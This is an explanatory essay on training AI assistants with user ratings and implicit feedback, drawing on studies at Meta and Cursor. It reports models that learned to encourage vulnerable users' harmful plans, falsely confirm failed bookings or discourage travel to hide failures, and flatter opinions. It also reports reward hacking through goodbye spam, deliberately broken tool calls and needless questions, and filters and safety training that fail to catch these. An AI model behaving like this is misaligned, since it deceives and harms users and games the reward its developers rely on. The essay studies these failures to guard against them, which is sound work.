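| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
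|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

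In each round, another language model simulated the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The software treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then trained the model to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs data because it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same question. The updated model then talked to new simulated users, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

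Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for them. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing the missing stock.

The booking results are perhaps more worrying, because they did not depend on users having any particular weakness. Users gave low ratings when the assistant admitted that the booking had failed. A false confirmation pleased them, since they would not discover the failure until later. A rating can reflect only what the user knows at the time, so training on it can reward an assistant for keeping the user uninformed.

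### The two per cent

Not every user in therapy conversations is likely to reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into a "gameable" group, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and a group who did not. The assistant could read notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice.

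In a version where 10% of users were gameable, the researchers tested the trained model twice on the same man, changing only the notes about him. He was three days clean and tempted to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but encouraged him to stay clean when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

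The model could distinguish gameable users from the others without a description of their weakness. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour to tell them apart. In another follow-up, the two groups began with identical notes and messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

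This targeting makes the fault hard to find. An assistant that fails every user in a group of 2% still behaves well in 98% of conversations. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model, because the test questions did not include the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

Commercial assistants with a memory also keep notes on their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user just before a question from that user. Unwarranted agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The experiment shows that many of the models already adjust their honesty to the person they are talking to, though it did not test whether they single out vulnerable people.

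### How realistic are the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the action-advice setting the simulation gave the harmful choice a pleasant outcome, which raised later ratings. In three of the four settings, the simulated users were also run by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model the researchers were training. The trained model may have learned to exploit quirks of these simulated users that real people don't share. Every conversation also received a rating, whereas real users rate very few.

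They reply that repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that they wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models learned to mislead real people evaluating their answers. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model normally has no information about the individual who will rate it.

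The reply is convincing for the false bookings, since hardly anyone can rate a failure they cannot see. For therapy talk, its strength depends on how many ratings the minority contributes. Suppose 2% of users rate one message in 100 and everyone else rates one in 1,000. The 2% then supply about 17% of all ratings. If lonely or dependent users also rate the most often, they could have far more influence on training than their share of users would imply.

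### Two safeguards and how they failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly decreased. The model's scores on standard safety tests did improve, so a company relying on them would have thought it had solved the problem.

As a second safeguard, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training, regardless of the user's rating. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

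In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter often let this through, even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions defined hiding errors from the user as deception. Users would eventually have discovered a false claim of success, but a user who decides to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed.

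In therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. Similarly, the Atari agent playing Road Runner ended up in the top corner, where its Blocker was weakest.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta has trained an assistant on the heart reactions that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to replies, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

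The researchers trained a reward model called P[Love] on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the assistant. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The other measures in the table come from separate tests, apart from the share of replies containing "bye":

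| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is real but amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. In their introduction, Han and colleagues describe gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score and had slightly more safety violations. Because a reward model produced the helpfulness score, it is hard to tell how much worse the answers were for users. The version with the lower weight is a more reasonable compromise.

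The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People tend to give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. P[Love] also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the researchers used separate rewards for safety and helpfulness.

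Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations about relationships and lifestyle also had some of the highest rates of risk to users' judgement. Meta's results cannot show whether the extra hearts came from better support or from more flattery.

### Four biases and a failed version

Researchers at Meta took a more cautious approach in a later paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The researchers also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They concluded that the chat model should not be optimised directly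 on these predictions, because the predictive models had four biases that it could exploit.

The first problem is delay. Users often rate the final answer but not the useful clarifying question before it, so the ratings favour a long answer over asking what the user meant. This is the credit assignment problem again, but a delay formula like TAMER's would not solve it, because the formula accounts for late ratings and these users never rate the question.

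Ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. Training on these ratings therefore rewards pleasantries, which is why Han and colleagues' model said goodbye so often. Nie and colleagues connect this bias with sycophancy in ChatGPT.

The third bias arises because average ratings differ between uses. Suppose 90% of ratings in romantic role-play are positive, but only 60% in image generation. A reward model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply. A chat model trained on those predictions may get more reward by making an ordinary answer sound like role-play.

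Finally, satisfaction carries over from earlier turns. A user who was delighted by the fifth reply may give the sixth a thumbs-up even if it is poor, and the signal model learns to detect a happy user instead of a good answer. Live trainers praised their agents much more than they blamed them, but they at least tried to judge the agent's latest action.

The twelfth version showed that a learned reward can badly mislead developers. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred the twelfth version's replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test with real users, the depth of engagement, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%, while its breadth hardly changed. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

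Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which the model had learned to score well on the reward model in ways that did not carry over to people. They cite the failure, along with the four biases, as a reason not to use the signals directly. But the result does not isolate the effect of thumbs ratings, because the main reward still came from annotators' comparisons. It shows that a score can rise sharply while the behaviour it is supposed to predict gets worse, which can also happen with paid raters.

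Meta now uses two of the signals, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, in a more limited way. Its software generates several replies to each prompt, ranks them and trains the next version on the best. The ranking still depends mainly on annotators' preferences, supplemented by the two signals. Meta also aims to keep the rate at which the reward model prefers each new version below 65%, and treats a large difference between user and internal traffic as a warning.

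These limits are sensible, but the ratings are still used in training. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies, and their model still produced the goodbyes. The protection comes mainly from giving the signals a small role and stopping training early.

The limits also don't address whether the product is good for people. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, which was the goal. But engagement also rises when a character keeps a lonely user talking until three in the morning, and that may be bad for the user.

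### Complaints as an alarm

User feedback probably contributed to the GPT-4o fault, but it also helped to expose it. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend after the launch, and its first statement thanked the people who had spoken up. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company withdrew the update after users complained of fawning replies. Neither account establishes which signal was decisive in the decision to withdraw it.

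Complaints work better as an alarm than ratings do as a reward, partly because complaints from a small minority of users can be enough to reveal a problem. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If only one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints, many of them with examples that its staff could check. Those users' ratings would barely have changed an average of all ratings.

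User feedback also remains a useful warning of failures only while the model isn't learning to suppress it. In the booking experiment, low ratings were a good sign of failed bookings until the model trained on them and learned to hide the failures. A user's message a week later asking where the ticket is would still reveal the failed booking, as long as nobody rewards the model for preventing such messages. The same applies to implicit signals, such as whether a programmer keeps an assistant's edit.

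P[Love] shows the same difference between measuring and training. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of which had been trained directly on hearts. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using P[Love] to block any release that would make users less happy, alongside checks on safety and accuracy. This use is reasonable, but a good score should not be enough to approve a release. The GPT-4o update would probably have passed such a check, because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

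Complaints also miss harm that users don't notice. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and then regretted it. Conversations like these received far fewer thumbs-up than average. But when users had come to believe something false with Claude's encouragement, they rated the conversations above average, and most expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. A company that waits for complaints will therefore hear much more often from users who regret sending a message than from users who hold a false belief.

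## A coding agent retrained on its users' reactions every few hours

Programmers give a coding assistant feedback just by carrying on with their work, whereas users of a chat assistant have to click a button to rate a reply. Programmers accept a suggestion or type over it, keep an edit or delete it, and complain when the program crashes. The company behind the code editor Cursor uses this implicit feedback to retrain its models while people work with them, and can release a new version every five hours. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The editor is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

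### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, Tab can show a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Sometimes the next edit is impossible to predict, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

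Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion is worth

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it pays to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. To set a different threshold $c$, a designer would give $1-c$ for acceptance and $-c$ for rejection. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. Otherwise, a closing bracket would earn as much as a finished function.

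The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, getting about the same amount of help with 30% fewer unwanted suggestions. This makes the editor more pleasant to use but is weak evidence of safety, because a rejected suggestion never enters the code and an accepted one may still contain a flaw.

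In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an outside team tried to reproduce the method. The team adapted an open-source editor plugin to report whether users accepted each suggestion within ten seconds, but had too few users, so it used a language model to score the suggestions instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than that of a model about 20 times its size. Because the scores came from a language model, they don't show whether programmers would have preferred the results.

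### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's agent for larger jobs, reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it learns mainly in simulated sessions, where the reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the simulations have to be realistic partly because the model can sometimes detect a fake environment.

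In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues add training on live use because the user is the hardest thing to simulate. Cursor gives users the current version of the model and records how they respond. Its software turns billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) into rewards and uses them to update the model's weights. The company then tests the new version, partly on tasks from its own engineers' sessions, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

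Cursor has not published its full reward formula, but *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures the company uses to compare versions of the software around its models. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's changes that are still in the user's code after a set time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of whether the agent did its job. Moving on to another feature suggests that it did, while pasting in an error report suggests a problem.

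The short cycle keeps the training data up to date. Policy-gradient methods estimate how to change the weights $\theta$ from

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

where $J$ is the average reward and the expectation covers actions chosen by the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Suppose one version writes too many comments, users object, and an update fixes this. If the next update used the old complaints again, it would cut the comments further, although the new version already writes the right number. Jackson and colleagues therefore try to train each version only, or almost only, on its own interactions.

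In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no baselines or margins of error. If 10% of interactions originally led to a dissatisfied message, the improvement would lower that to 9.69%, and distinguishing this drop from chance would take roughly 70,000 interactions with each version. Each update needs a large batch of reactions because individual ones are very noisy.

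User reactions also depend on more than the model. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft reports that users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped showing ones they had already ignored, even though the model was the same. Microsoft trains this model on rewards from a language-model grader and uses people's reactions only in A/B tests. This keeps the model from learning to exploit its users directly, but it could still learn to exploit the grader.

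When one user complains, everyone else using that version is exposed to the same fault until the next release. Still, five hours is much shorter than the several days that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update remained in use.

### Broken calls and needless questions

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing.

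Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. A proper attempt then averages 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points, while a broken call carries no penalty. Training never rewards the broken call directly, but it makes proper attempts at hard tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1, broken calls can become more likely. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted runs could bias an agent in a similar way.

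Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem, but Cursor does track tool errors. Heule and Katz describe automatic alerts that go off when a model makes many more errors with a tool than usual.

In the other, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. Because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became less attractive than editing, and the editing rate would have dropped sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

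Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but making no suggestion is correct when Tab can't predict the next edit. Composer's case is different because the user has asked for a change and wants it made. Composer had exploited much the same loophole as the simulated lander that avoided every intervention by never landing.

But some of these questions may have been useful. Robots under agent-gated control are supposed to ask for help before a risky step. A reward that pushes the editing rate back up could discourage necessary questions as well as needless ones. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but they don't report how often it did so after the fix.

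### Faults that users keep

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. In live training, each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" because real users want working code and object when they don't get it.

Their examples support this only in part. Cursor says its own monitoring, not user complaints, exposed the needless questions. Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and monitoring tools helped Cursor discover this.

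The argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly:

| Fault | When the user is likely to notice | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | Within minutes | Penalty |
| The agent deletes a database | Soon, but perhaps too late to recover the data | Penalty |
| Any logged-in customer can open another customer's invoices | Perhaps only after an attack | Reward for a kept edit |

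In the case in the last row, training could even make the agent less safe. Suppose users keep 95% of edits that leave out the permission check, because everything seems to work, but only 90% of edits that include it, because the check sometimes locks out a test account. A reward for kept edits would favour leaving out the check. The simulated booking assistant learned to hide failures for a similar reason.

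Cursor sells a separate tool for finding such flaws. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka, September 2026) introduces an automated security reviewer that looks for missing permission checks, passwords left in code and insecure default settings. Lalkaka notes that conventional scanners can miss a permission check that has stopped working after a change elsewhere in the code. A separate reviewer is a sensible safeguard, but it protects the agent's later users only if Cursor also trains the agent on the reviewer's findings.

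Kept edits are also becoming weaker evidence that anyone has approved the code. At the start of 2026, 7% of agent-generated changes in Cursor were committed (saved to the project's history) without a separate manual step to accept them. By 16 May the share was 36.3%, according to Cursor data quoted by Hyrax (2026). Developers are probably reading less of the code. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, interprets the increase as about 40% of developers no longer personally checking it, which goes a little too far because people can read code without clicking to accept it. Cursor also reports that, over the same period, edits per developer nearly tripled and the typical pull request more than doubled in size.

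Meanwhile, the share of accepted AI code still present after an hour rose from about 76% to 81%, according to a summary of Cursor's data by TraeAI. Better models or less checking could explain the increase. Suppose 10% of edits are faulty, and users spot and remove every faulty edit they read. If they read 93% of the edits, they keep 90.7%, and if they read 64%, they keep 93.6%, although the agent has not improved. A general decline in checking couldn't by itself explain the result of a properly randomised A/B test, because both groups check their code under the same conditions. But a version could still win such a test by writing edits that people are less inclined to check.

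None of the three Composer results measures safety directly. Response time has almost nothing to do with safety, and people keep edits for many reasons. Dissatisfied follow-ups come closest, because a user whose database was deleted will complain. Cursor's researchers listed deleted databases, broken code and leaked secrets as risks of letting agents run commands without approval, in a February 2026 post excerpted on Hatena. But the measure also counts complaints about style. If 10,000 of every 100,000 interactions led to a dissatisfied message, a 3.13% improvement would remove 313 of those messages. The number of deleted databases could rise from 1 to 20 and the total number of dissatisfied messages would still fall by 294.

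Collecting training data also creates a security risk. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026) reports that an attacker copied records of coding sessions that the company was permitted to use for training. A few contained passwords or access keys, which the attacker used to get into Cursor's internal tools and eventually to publish a malicious editor extension. Up to 5,000 users may have received the extension in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed it. Cursor doesn't say whether it had used these records for live training, but any company that learns from real sessions has to store similar material.

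### Longer tasks and fewer judgements

Most sessions are still short, so Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user only every few hours. Users would then give feedback less often, but it would be clearer because they would be judging a finished result rather than a single edit. Going from one judgement every ten minutes to one every four hours would reduce the number in an eight-hour day from 48 to two.

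Judging a long task only once also makes credit assignment harder. In a run with hundreds of tool calls, one bad call hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added written feedback at the point of the mistake. For example, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and calculates how this changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the reminder, for that step only. This is a good way to correct an error once it has been found, but a missing permission check in a program that seems to work may never prompt a reminder.

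Longer tasks also fit badly with frequent releases. By the time a user judges a six-hour task, Cursor may already have replaced the version that did it. The company would then have to release less often or train on feedback about an older version. Hidden faults take even longer to show up in feedback. If a security flaw goes unnoticed for two weeks, Cursor could release 67 more versions in that time, some of them trained on data that counted the flawed edit as a success.
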